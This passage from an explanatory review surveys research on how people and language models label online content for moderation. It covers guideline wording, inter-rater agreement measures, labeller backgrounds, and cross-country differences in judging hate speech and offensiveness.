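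This disagreement rests on an older one between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. In 1958 they debated whether a rule's text is enough to settle most cases, as Hart held, or whether one must always consider the rule's purpose, as Fuller did. Suppose a forum bans obscene language, and a user quotes an obscene message she received in order to report it. On Fuller's view, a labeller who finds no violation may have applied the rule correctly, and judging the message by the list of features gives the wrong answer, whereas on Hart's view the forum should probably rewrite its rule.

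Balagopalan and colleagues argue that prejudice doesn't explain the gap, since it was largest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against protected groups would have little effect. That seems right, but a general reluctance to accuse anyone could still explain it. Testing whether that reluctance makes labels better or worse would require comparing both kinds of label with decisions that the platform's own policy experts had reached after careful review. The 2023 experiment didn't include this comparison, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly since.

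### Detailed guidelines and agreement

None of the four codes defined its vaguer terms, such as "obscene" or "high skin exposure". Röttger and colleagues tested what happens when labellers get a detailed definition. They randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets.

The opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The guideline group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They had detailed guidelines to consult and were told to disregard their personal feelings. The definition group got the same question as the guideline group but only a one-sentence definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members because they belong to it.

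| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Labellers in the opinion group agreed about 74% of the time, but the figures imply that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. Their kappa is therefore (0.739 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674), or 0.20.

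Labellers given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their opinion, and the posts that divided each group did not differ systematically. The definition group had probably fallen back on their own views. A newspaper that replaces "Is this comment threatening?" with one sentence from its policy may get the same result.

Röttger and colleagues chose only hard cases, tweets on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, and they tested a single set of guidelines. A random sample of tweets or a worse set of guidelines could give quite different figures.

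Kappa measures whether different people reach the same answer from the same instructions, so a high kappa also doesn't show that the instructions are right. If a guideline said that every post containing a swear word is hate speech, labellers would agree almost perfectly, but many of the labels would be wrong. Two platforms could write opposite rules on reclaimed slurs and each get a kappa of 0.78. Röttger and colleagues claim only that written guidelines produce this kind of consistency, though they add that outsiders can read a written guideline and object to it.

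Agreement between labellers does not prove that they followed the guidelines. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of people sort 200 news sentences into subjective and objective ones, using 12 guidelines. One pair labelled the sentences in the usual way, and reported that they looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relied more and more on their own criteria. The other pair had to name the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the label from their choice. On a scale similar to kappa, this second pair's agreement on the label was 0.46 for the first hundred sentences and 0.58 for the rest. Their agreement on which guidelines applied was lower, at 0.29 and 0.39, so they often reached the same label for different reasons. Naming the guidelines took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared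 with 60 for ordinary labelling. The evidence is limited, because the study had only four labellers and did not include hate speech.

### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Both research teams use the word "descriptive", but they mean different things by it. For Röttger and colleagues, labelling is descriptive if it collects people's own beliefs, which this text calls opinion-seeking labelling. They call it prescriptive if everyone must apply one written standard, or in plainer words if it is guideline-applying labelling. For Balagopalan and colleagues, a label is descriptive if the question was about features and normative if it was about a violation. The two distinctions cut across each other:

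| | Labellers give their own view | Labellers apply a written standard |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a feature or category | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" |
| Question about a violation | "Should a platform ban this post?" | "Does this post break our rule on hate speech?" |

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both of Röttger's approaches belong in the top row, because even the group given guidelines judged whether a post was hate speech rather than whether it broke a rule. They cite Röttger's paper as an example of researchers who think carefully about labelling but still assume that a model can learn to make judgements from answers about features.

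The criticism describes the wording accurately, but the wording may not matter here. Most people know that platforms ban hate speech, so a labeller who says that a post meets the criteria has come close to saying that it should be removed. Röttger's distinction also shows a weakness in the judgement labels. The rule group, much like the definition group, saw a short code with undefined terms, so its verdicts may largely reflect the labellers' own standards. A platform needs people to apply its full policy and decide whether a post violates it (the bottom right cell), but neither team combined detailed guidelines with a question about a violation.

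Whether labellers are asked for their opinions or told to apply a written standard also affects whether their answers should be combined. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that most reduce several labellers' answers to a single label. According to the survey, this is appropriate when the labellers were applying one interpretation, but counterproductive when the purpose was to record a range of views.

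### Language models as labellers

Companies and researchers increasingly give labelling questions to language models. No published study seems to have asked them both of Balagopalan's questions, but several experiments in 2026 compared asking for one overall verdict with asking a set of narrower questions. In moderation tasks, the overall verdict was often harsher, the opposite of the result with human labellers.

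Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a pilot with one overall question, their human labellers agreed little with one another (kappa = 0.175). The researchers then split the task in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of about 26,000 comments with the single question and 21.8% with the split version. People also labelled a sample of the comments, in which they confirmed 49% of the model's flags from the single question and 61% from the split version.

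The direction of this change is partly explained by arithmetic, since an additional question that must also get a yes can only remove flags, whereas an additional banned feature in one of Balagopalan's codes can only add them. But splitting the question also corrected a mistake. With the single question, GPT-5.2 tended to flag comments that combined words about immigration with a negative tone, even if they only criticized a policy. In comments about welfare and economic competition, the split reduced the share it flagged from 62% to 34%, almost the same as the human rate. It didn't help with comments about border control, where the share the model flagged was still 49 percentage points above the human rate.

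*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) found a similar effect in images. When a model judged an image against the full text of a platform's content rule, it reported a violation in 12.1% of cases where there was none. When the researchers turned the rule into neutral checks for concrete things in the image and had a program combine the results, the rate fell to 2.0%. They think that the language of prohibition itself makes models more likely to find violations. By contrast, people who read a prohibition in Balagopalan's experiment became more cautious.

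Whether models judge too harshly or too leniently can also depend on what the rule is about. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had GPT-4.1 score texts from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and approval of harm, and computed labels from the scores. They then gave four other models a written criterion and asked for a direct verdict. On a collection of online comments, the models were too harsh when the criterion concerned surface wording. They caught 83 to 94% of the violations but matched only 57 to 63% of the computed labels, because they often flagged mild, joking or quoted language. When the criterion concerned the writer's intent, some models were far too lenient. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 25% of the violations and GPT-5.2 caught 33%. The researchers measured harshness and leniency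 against GPT-4.1's scores and cut-offs they chose themselves, although they report that human checks on a sample largely supported the computed labels.

Splitting a question into parts doesn't always make labels more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a reference text supports an answer, a task outside moderation. On one dataset, all four models were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate with a single overall question than with separate checks of the answer's parts.

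Details that seem technical can also change the labels. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions constant and varied only the layout, such as whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and layout. Much of this variation came from the choice of model, but layout also mattered, and its effects were hard to predict. Showing six tweets at a time raised the hate-speech share for three models and lowered it for four.

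The researchers could compare these models with people because Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had already collected human labels for the same tweets using five versions of a form. The human labels also changed with the form, as did the predictions of classifiers trained on them. But asking about offensive language and hate speech together, instead of separately, lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points and raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points. A company that tests its questions on people therefore can't assume that a model will respond in the same way.

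Running the same prompt again won't reveal how much the labels depend on its layout. Median kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.91 between repeated runs of one layout and 0.76 between different layouts. The models' stated confidence was no substitute for comparing layouts, and asking for it changed the labels. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two reasonable layouts on the same items before trusting the totals.

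The length of the policy can also change the label. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested 57 rules by asking models whether a particular rule had been broken, showing them either that rule alone or the complete set. The models found violations less often when they saw the complete set. A platform that tests each paragraph of its policy separately may therefore find that its AI moderator flags fewer violations when the prompt contains the whole policy.

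## Studies of who does the labelling and why labellers disagree

People who answer the same question about the same comment still disagree, and slips seem to explain only a small part of this. When Ana calls the Thursday comment a threat and Dev doesn't, the cause could be carelessness, missing context, different knowledge or different values. A simple test for each is whether something would change the answer:

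| Cause | What would change the answer |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Asking the same person again |
| Missing context | Showing the thread or saying who wrote the comment |
| Different knowledge | Explaining a slang word or an allusion |
| Different values | None of these |

A platform can reduce the first three kinds of disagreement with more checks and more information. When labellers disagree because their values differ, it has to choose whose values to follow. Few studies have run these tests. Most compare the answers of different groups of people, usually within the United States, and the reasons for the differences have to be inferred.

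### Beliefs and personal experience

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs. For the prejudiced posts, these beliefs went closely with the ratings:

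| Belief or leaning | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |

Racist beliefs account statistically for about a third of the variation in these ratings (the square of the correlation). Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

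Random carelessness would weaken these correlations, so it can't explain why they are so strong. But part of the largest correlation is almost guaranteed by overlap between the scale for racist beliefs and the posts. The scale covers denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts argues that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist. The correlation also doesn't separate values from knowledge, because a person who thinks discrimination is rare may be mistaken about the facts, indifferent to them, or both.

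The correlations were much weaker for the other posts. People with more racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09), and Black and white participants' ratings did not differ significantly. Conservatives found the swearing somewhat more offensive (correlation 0.17).

In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings, but the associations looked weaker, and Sap and colleagues report no significant association between ratings of these posts and the raters' race, gender or politics. The second study measured each belief with a single question, which is less reliable than a full scale. The first had also averaged each person's ratings over five posts,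 which reduces chance variation.

Both studies asked for personal opinions. Röttger's experiment suggests that detailed guidelines would have narrowed the differences, but nobody knows by how much. In a pilot comparison, Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for the prejudiced posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

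Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, also asked about people's experiences. They had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan, and collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments. They then estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column below converts these odds into percentages, assuming the comparison group calls 30% of comments toxic.

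| Trait | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important (compared with not important) | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.78 | 25% |

Past targets may have knowledge that lets them recognize a veiled insult others miss, or they may see the same insult as everyone else and be less willing to tolerate it. The ratings would look the same either way. Causation could also run in the other direction. Kumar and colleagues asked about past experiences after the rating task, and someone who calls many comments toxic may describe more of their own past that way too. But then we would expect witnesses to flag more comments as well, and they flagged fewer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses have seen worse and judge new comments by comparison.

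One result does suggest that some disagreement comes from values. About 30% of participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw, even though roughly a tenth of these people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A platform that treats "toxic" as meaning "remove" would misread those raters' answers.

Political leaning made almost no difference in this survey: conservatives' odds of flagging a comment were 1.02 times those of liberals. This may be compatible with the first study by Sap and colleagues, where conservatives were more lenient towards prejudiced posts and stricter about swearing. Such differences can cancel out over a random mix of comments, so two groups can flag the same share of comments and still disagree about which ones.

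### Asking the people a comment is about

If labellers' backgrounds affect their labels, one possible remedy is to have members of a group label the comments about that group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tried this on 25,500 news comments, most chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Each comment received five ratings each from African American labellers, LGBTQ labellers and a control pool of people who were neither.

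The differences were small. The LGBTQ pool had about 1.05 times the control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the African American pool's odds were about 1.4 times the control pool's. For about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The specialised pool's average was higher about as often as it was lower, and with five people per pool, some of these gaps would occur by chance.

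The odds ratio of 1.05 for LGBTQ labellers is much lower than the 1.64 in Kumar's survey. The two studies used different comments and statistical models, and recruitment may also have contributed to the gap. Goyal's contractor gave candidates 50 test questions, explained their mistakes, required 75% accuracy and chose the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it still favoured people who shared the company's idea of toxicity. A platform that recruits a diverse panel and then screens it this way may lose some of the differences of opinion it wanted.

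Members of a group may also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word, an insult aimed at women. They recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQ and women's communities, each of whom labelled 100 posts containing one of the slurs. Among other things, labellers said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author didn't.

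The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also copes with missing answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is read like kappa, and a negative value means that people agree less than they would by chance. For the n-word with a Black author, 24% of the answers favoured reporting. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 36.8% of posts. The published alpha of 0.17 implies that labellers actually disagreed on about 30.5% (1 − 30.5/36.8 = 0.17). Two labellers gave the same answer on roughly 70% of posts, but mostly because "no" was the common answer.

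| | Anti-gay slur | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall alpha | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Alpha on reporting, author in the group | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Alpha on reporting, author outside it | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Answers in favour of reporting, author in the group | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Answers in favour of reporting, author outside it | 56% | 56% | 54% |

The overall figures are close to the average alpha across all seven questions, some of which were harder, such as what kind of reclamation a post showed. A common threshold for high agreement is 0.80.

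Chance and colleagues tested one kind of missing context directly by varying the author's identity. For the n-word, the share of answers in favour of reporting more than doubled when the author was an outsider. But labellers agreed little even when they all made the same assumption about the author.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from differences in what labellers knew. One labeller took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Several posts used the anti-gay slur in its British sense of a cigarette. Interviews with seven of the labellers suggested that other differences had more to do with values or personal history. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they felt it belonged more to gay men. The study can't show how much each cause contributed, and without repeat labels it can't measure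 carelessness.

The sample was small and specialised, so it supports only limited conclusions, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that their results generalise. Where six people labelled the posts for a slur, each belonged to a third of the pairs, so one unusual labeller could lower alpha considerably. The researchers recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, whose members may not resemble other people in their communities. Some labellers were not native English speakers. The labellers received no training and were told to answer from their own experience, so this was opinion-seeking labelling, which allows for disagreement. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show whether membership of the group makes labels more or less consistent. Still, 21 people are enough to show that members of the same group can disagree, so a platform that asks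 one Black labeller about the n-word shouldn't treat the reply as the community's view.

*GRASP* (2023) describes a way to compare agreement among labellers within a group with agreement across groups, and to check whether the result could be due to chance. In two datasets, it found systematic disagreement between some subgroups defined by more than one trait, but it doesn't identify the reasons.

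Perspective's scores also matched the labellers' judgements poorly. Chance and colleagues compared its "identity attack" score for each post with the share of labellers who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when labellers assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author was an outsider. The scores were much closer to people's judgements about outsiders, which would lead to wrongful flags on Black users' posts. For the anti-gay slur, the gap was about 0.3 in both cases. The exact sizes of the gaps mean little, because the comparison treats the scores as probabilities of a report, which they were not designed to be.

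### Inferring reasons from labels and moderators' decisions

Asking labellers to explain every answer is expensive, and people often misreport their own reasons. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead try to infer each labeller's implicit policy from the labels alone. A language model tags the features of each conversation. A program then searches for short rules, based on those features, that reproduce one labeller's answers, for example "unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the chatbot changes the subject".

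To test the method, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly reflected this difference. When five language models labelled without such instructions, the rules and a similar scoring model predicted between 71% and 83% of their labels.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to ratings from 123 people, who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, and compared the resulting rules with rules inferred from experts' labels. Some people marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. The researchers call this a misunderstanding, because the task was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The researchers blame the policy, since it didn't say whether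 changing the subject was acceptable. They also found differences between groups, which they attribute to values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older people to call this unsafe.

The method gives a platform specific things to check, which a low alpha does not. The rules show what people disagree about but, as the researchers acknowledge, not why. Someone who penalizes a safe reply to a hateful user may have misread the instructions, or may think that a friendly answer encourages hatred. The platform could find out by repeating the instructions and asking again.

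Professional and volunteer moderators know their rules better than most paid labellers, but they disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers moderate with the help of simple bots. About one in seven decisions belonged to disputed cases, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions.

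Many of these disputes had little to do with values. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A human moderator could reverse that removal without disagreeing about the rule.

Disputes between humans are more informative about judgement. In 11,587 pairs of opposing decisions, the moderator who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experts correct less experienced peers, which would make differences in knowledge an important cause of disagreement. But 51 days is a small difference among moderators who may serve for years, and senior moderators may also get their way because juniors defer to them. They treat the last decision as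 the correct one, so their study can't distinguish better judgement from higher rank.

Trolling, hate speech and coordinated raids from other communities made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. All three depend on intent, which is often unclear from the text, so missing context probably contributes to the disagreement. This can't be confirmed from the logs, because moderators recorded usable reasons for only about 594,000 of 3.7 million comments and may have discussed the hard cases in private. The sample is also limited to 24 communities that chose to publish their logs, many of which discuss politics or other controversial subjects.

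### How well group membership predicts a person's labels

A common reply to research on labellers' backgrounds is that demographic traits are a poor guide to how any one person will label. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this on 5,002 of the labellers from Kumar's survey. Their basic model learned to predict each person's labels from that person's other labels. They then added gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a check, they also assigned people to groups at random.

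Information about labellers' real groups did not significantly improve the predictions. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without this information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) similarly found that a model could predict people's toxicity ratings well from their survey answers and earlier ratings, without their demographic traits, although adding the true traits helped somewhat.

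These results are a good reason not to assume that a labeller represents a group, but they don't show that groups label alike. Orlikowski's model was already trained on about 17 labels per person on average, and those labels partly reflect any effect of the person's traits. The researchers also tested only one trait at a time and left out race, experience of harassment and religion, which had one of the strongest associations in Kumar's survey.

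A real difference between groups can also be a poor guide to individuals. In Sap's first study, the gap between Black and white participants was 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time, only a little more often than the 50% expected by chance.

The reference label depends on the whole panel, though, so a small difference between groups of labellers can change it. Suppose 45% of people who have never been targets of toxic content would call a comment toxic. With Kumar's odds ratio of 1.48, about 55% of past targets would too. A large panel drawn from the first group would usually label the comment "acceptable", while one drawn from past targets would usually label it "violates".

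## Comparisons between countries and the case for and against one worldwide standard

Most studies of labellers' backgrounds compare groups within the United States, but the largest platforms apply one set of rules to users almost everywhere. If people in different countries label the same posts differently, where a platform hires its labellers affects which posts it removes. International studies find such differences, although the headline figures overstate them.

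### The same posts in five English-speaking countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a collection of 1,580 English posts, each labelled "hate" or "non-hate" by people in Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American collection. They found the other 600 on Reddit and under YouTube news videos from the four countries outside North America, by searching for words that local people had named as hateful. Five people per country labelled each post after reading a definition of hate speech, and their majority vote became the country's label.

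All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK.

Much of this disagreement would have appeared even if the five countries had held identical views. If 40% of people in every country would call a post hateful, and five people from each country voted on it, all five countries would reach the same majority only about 15% of the time. To allow for chance, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of five labels for each post from all 25, ignoring nationality. These mixed groups agreed on about 81% of posts, only two percentage points more than the average pair of countries. Some pairs of countries differed from the mixed groups' rate by more than chance would explain. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often, and Australia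 and the UK almost three points more often.

The comparison with mixed groups probably understates the effect of nationality, because where countries differ, two groups drawn from all of them will often disagree too. Two separate panels from one country would be a better baseline, but five labels per country were too few for that.

Recruitment could also have affected the results. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, and Singapore was the only country where the researchers recruited through a company called Tictag. But the recruitment company can't explain everything, because American and British labellers came through different companies and still agreed more often than the mixed groups did.

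Lee and colleagues also had language models from late 2023 label the posts. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the US labels but only 74.7% of Singapore's. The gap remained on posts where all five of a country's labellers agreed (95.3% for the US and 87.1% for Singapore), so it probably wasn't only because American labellers agreed with each other more than Singaporeans did. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4 matched slightly fewer of Singapore's labels, 73.3%. The older GPT-3.5 matched British labels most often and South African labels least often, with a gap of about three percentage points.

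### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

In a larger study, *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's collections. Each person rated 40 items from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"), including a few obviously harmless ones to check that they were paying attention. Participants then completed a questionnaire about their moral values.

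*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same data, reports average ratings of 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the group of East and Southeast Asian countries that includes China. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about 0.3 standard deviations, similar to the gap between Black and white Americans in Sap's first study. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Country is therefore a weak predictor of how a person will rate a comment, but a small average difference can still change the majority label on a post that divides raters.

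Two of the six moral values in the questionnaire, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly explained the regional gaps. People who scored one point higher on Care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for Purity was 0.05. These effects are small, and a country's average score on either value had no significant effect of its own. The study can't show that the values caused the ratings. Still, the results give some reason to look at what people believe instead of treating their nationality as the explanation.

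Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, such as Muslims, Christians or transgender people. Hate-speech rules mostly concern such groups, so regional differences may matter more for these rules than one would expect from the overall averages.

Regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still significant, among the half of participants who received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. In Röttger's experiment, a short definition did not improve agreement, but detailed guidelines improved it greatly. Neither CREHate nor D3CODE gave labellers a platform's full rules, so neither shows how much people from different countries would disagree when applying them.

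### Which harms people consider most serious

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content. Participants read short scenarios, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects, and said how much they would fine the poster and how much Facebook should spend to remove the content at once. The researchers scaled the answers to make currencies comparable, averaged them, and ranked the harms within each country. The table gives the median rank of several categories in five of the countries, where 1 is the most serious harm and 66 the least.

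| Category | US | Brazil | India | Egypt | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | 5.5 | 9 | 13 | 18.5 | 18 |
| Violence | 23 | 27 | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 39.5 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 43.5 |
| Sale of regulated goods, such as marijuana | 42 | 46.5 | 31 | 48.5 | 23 |
| Spam and abuse of the platform | 59.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 56.5 |

Every country's top six included at least one harm to vulnerable groups and consisted mostly of large-scale harms such as terrorism. Clickbait ranked last in six countries and second to last in Vietnam and Egypt. Countries disagreed most about the sexualisation of minors and pictures of self-injury, each of which ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. For 18 of the 66 harms, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart.

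Jiang and colleagues conclude that the results count against a single set of rules for everyone. However, the countries' rankings were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.89. Small errors can also change ranks in the middle of the list. On the US list, each harm was typically only about 3% more severe than the one below it, so an error of 10% in a harm's average could move it by three places. Only about 100 people per country rated each harm. Such an error could produce many of the smaller gaps between countries, but is unlikely to produce a gap of 45 places, which on the US curve means almost a fourfold difference in severity.

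The agreement at the two ends also results partly from how the rankings are combined, because a harm can come near the top of the combined ranking only if most countries put it there.

People can rank two harms differently and still want a platform to ban both. An Egyptian who ranks sexual content above violence and an American who does the reverse might accept the same list of prohibitions. The survey is therefore better evidence for letting moderators prioritize different problems in each country than for giving each country its own rules.

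### Disagreement over meaning and over values

International comparisons mix disagreements over what a post means with disagreements over values, and an explanation can settle only the first kind. One post in CREHate is a racist joke about trees in Harlem. Labellers in four countries called it hateful, but those in South Africa did not. Perhaps fewer of them knew that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Another post mentions the repeal of "377A", which makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that this was Singapore's law against sex between men.

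Two of the CREHate researchers read 400 posts whose labels differed between countries and assigned a likely reason for each disagreement. The most common reason was sarcasm, followed by labellers' personal bias on divisive topics. The broader category of ambiguity, including sarcasm and wordplay, accounted for 44.3% of the reasons, and subjectivity, including personal bias and views on swearing, for 37.5%.

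In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) found more disagreement over values. They translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had at least five native speakers label each version in the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China. On average, labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes, compared with 79% for randomly mixed groups. Labels from the US and India matched least often, at 67%. The researchers asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain the memes that Americans and Indians labelled differently.

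| Explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity about minorities, social norms and values | 53.6% |
| Historical or political context, or a stereotype missing from one country | 31.0% |
| Ambiguity or individual preference | 10.3% |
| Language error | 5.2% |

The first row is mostly about values and the second mostly about knowledge. For example, only German labellers found a meme about New Year in Cologne hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, the city recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, almost half of them for sexual offences, and a national argument about refugees followed. Someone in Mexico who had never heard of these events could easily take the caption for a harmless greeting.

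These shares depend heavily on the material. Bui and colleagues removed memes with wordplay and had native speakers check the translations, which left fewer misunderstandings to find. Lee and colleagues deliberately searched for local insults. In both studies, the explanations came from people interpreting labels that others had given. Giving the original labellers the missing information and asking them again would be a more direct test.

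Translation can remove meaning that a moderator needs. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested models on memes made in six languages, including Arabic and Bengali. Translating the captions first made the models worse at detecting hate. But when GPT-4o-mini was given no example, it did worse on average with instructions in the memes' own language than with instructions in English, partly because it flagged sensitive words even in harmless or sarcastic posts.

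### What the comparisons miss

Studies that use only English text can't separate culture from language very well. D3CODE accepted only people who reported a high level of English, whose views may differ from those of most of their neighbours. Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the group of countries around China. It seems unlikely that native speakers understood the English comments less often. People elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of the apparent cultural differences come from guesses.

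Results for China depend heavily on study design. Chinese participants gave the lowest ratings in D3CODE, averaging under 0.6. But in *Multi3Hate*, Chinese participants labelled 63% of memes with Mandarin captions as hate speech, a higher share than in any other country. The two studies used different people, questions and material, so neither result is a good basis for calling Chinese people tolerant or strict.

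English material also leaves out many insults that matter elsewhere. Different countries' labels matched less often on the posts that Lee and colleagues collected locally than on the mostly North American ones (76.2% against 80.5%). A study that only translates or reuses American posts would therefore probably underestimate how often labellers disagree about posts from their own countries.

Treating each country as one culture also hides disagreement within it. In *D3CODE*, agreement among people from the same region was only 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the researchers had chosen many of the comments because they were divisive. Social differences within a country, such as caste, can also be large, but *D3CODE* did not analyse caste because it compared only demographic categories that people recognize in most places. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*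 (2026) examined 1.76 million comments about identity groups from Singapore's English, Chinese and Malay online communities. The communities differed most in whom they attacked, and less in how and why. A panel of five Singaporeans who label only English posts could miss many of these differences.

### Whether language models know whose norm applies

A model that moderates content worldwide has to recognize which norms are local. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge in 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The test covers chatbots' replies to users, not the moderation of posts, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation.

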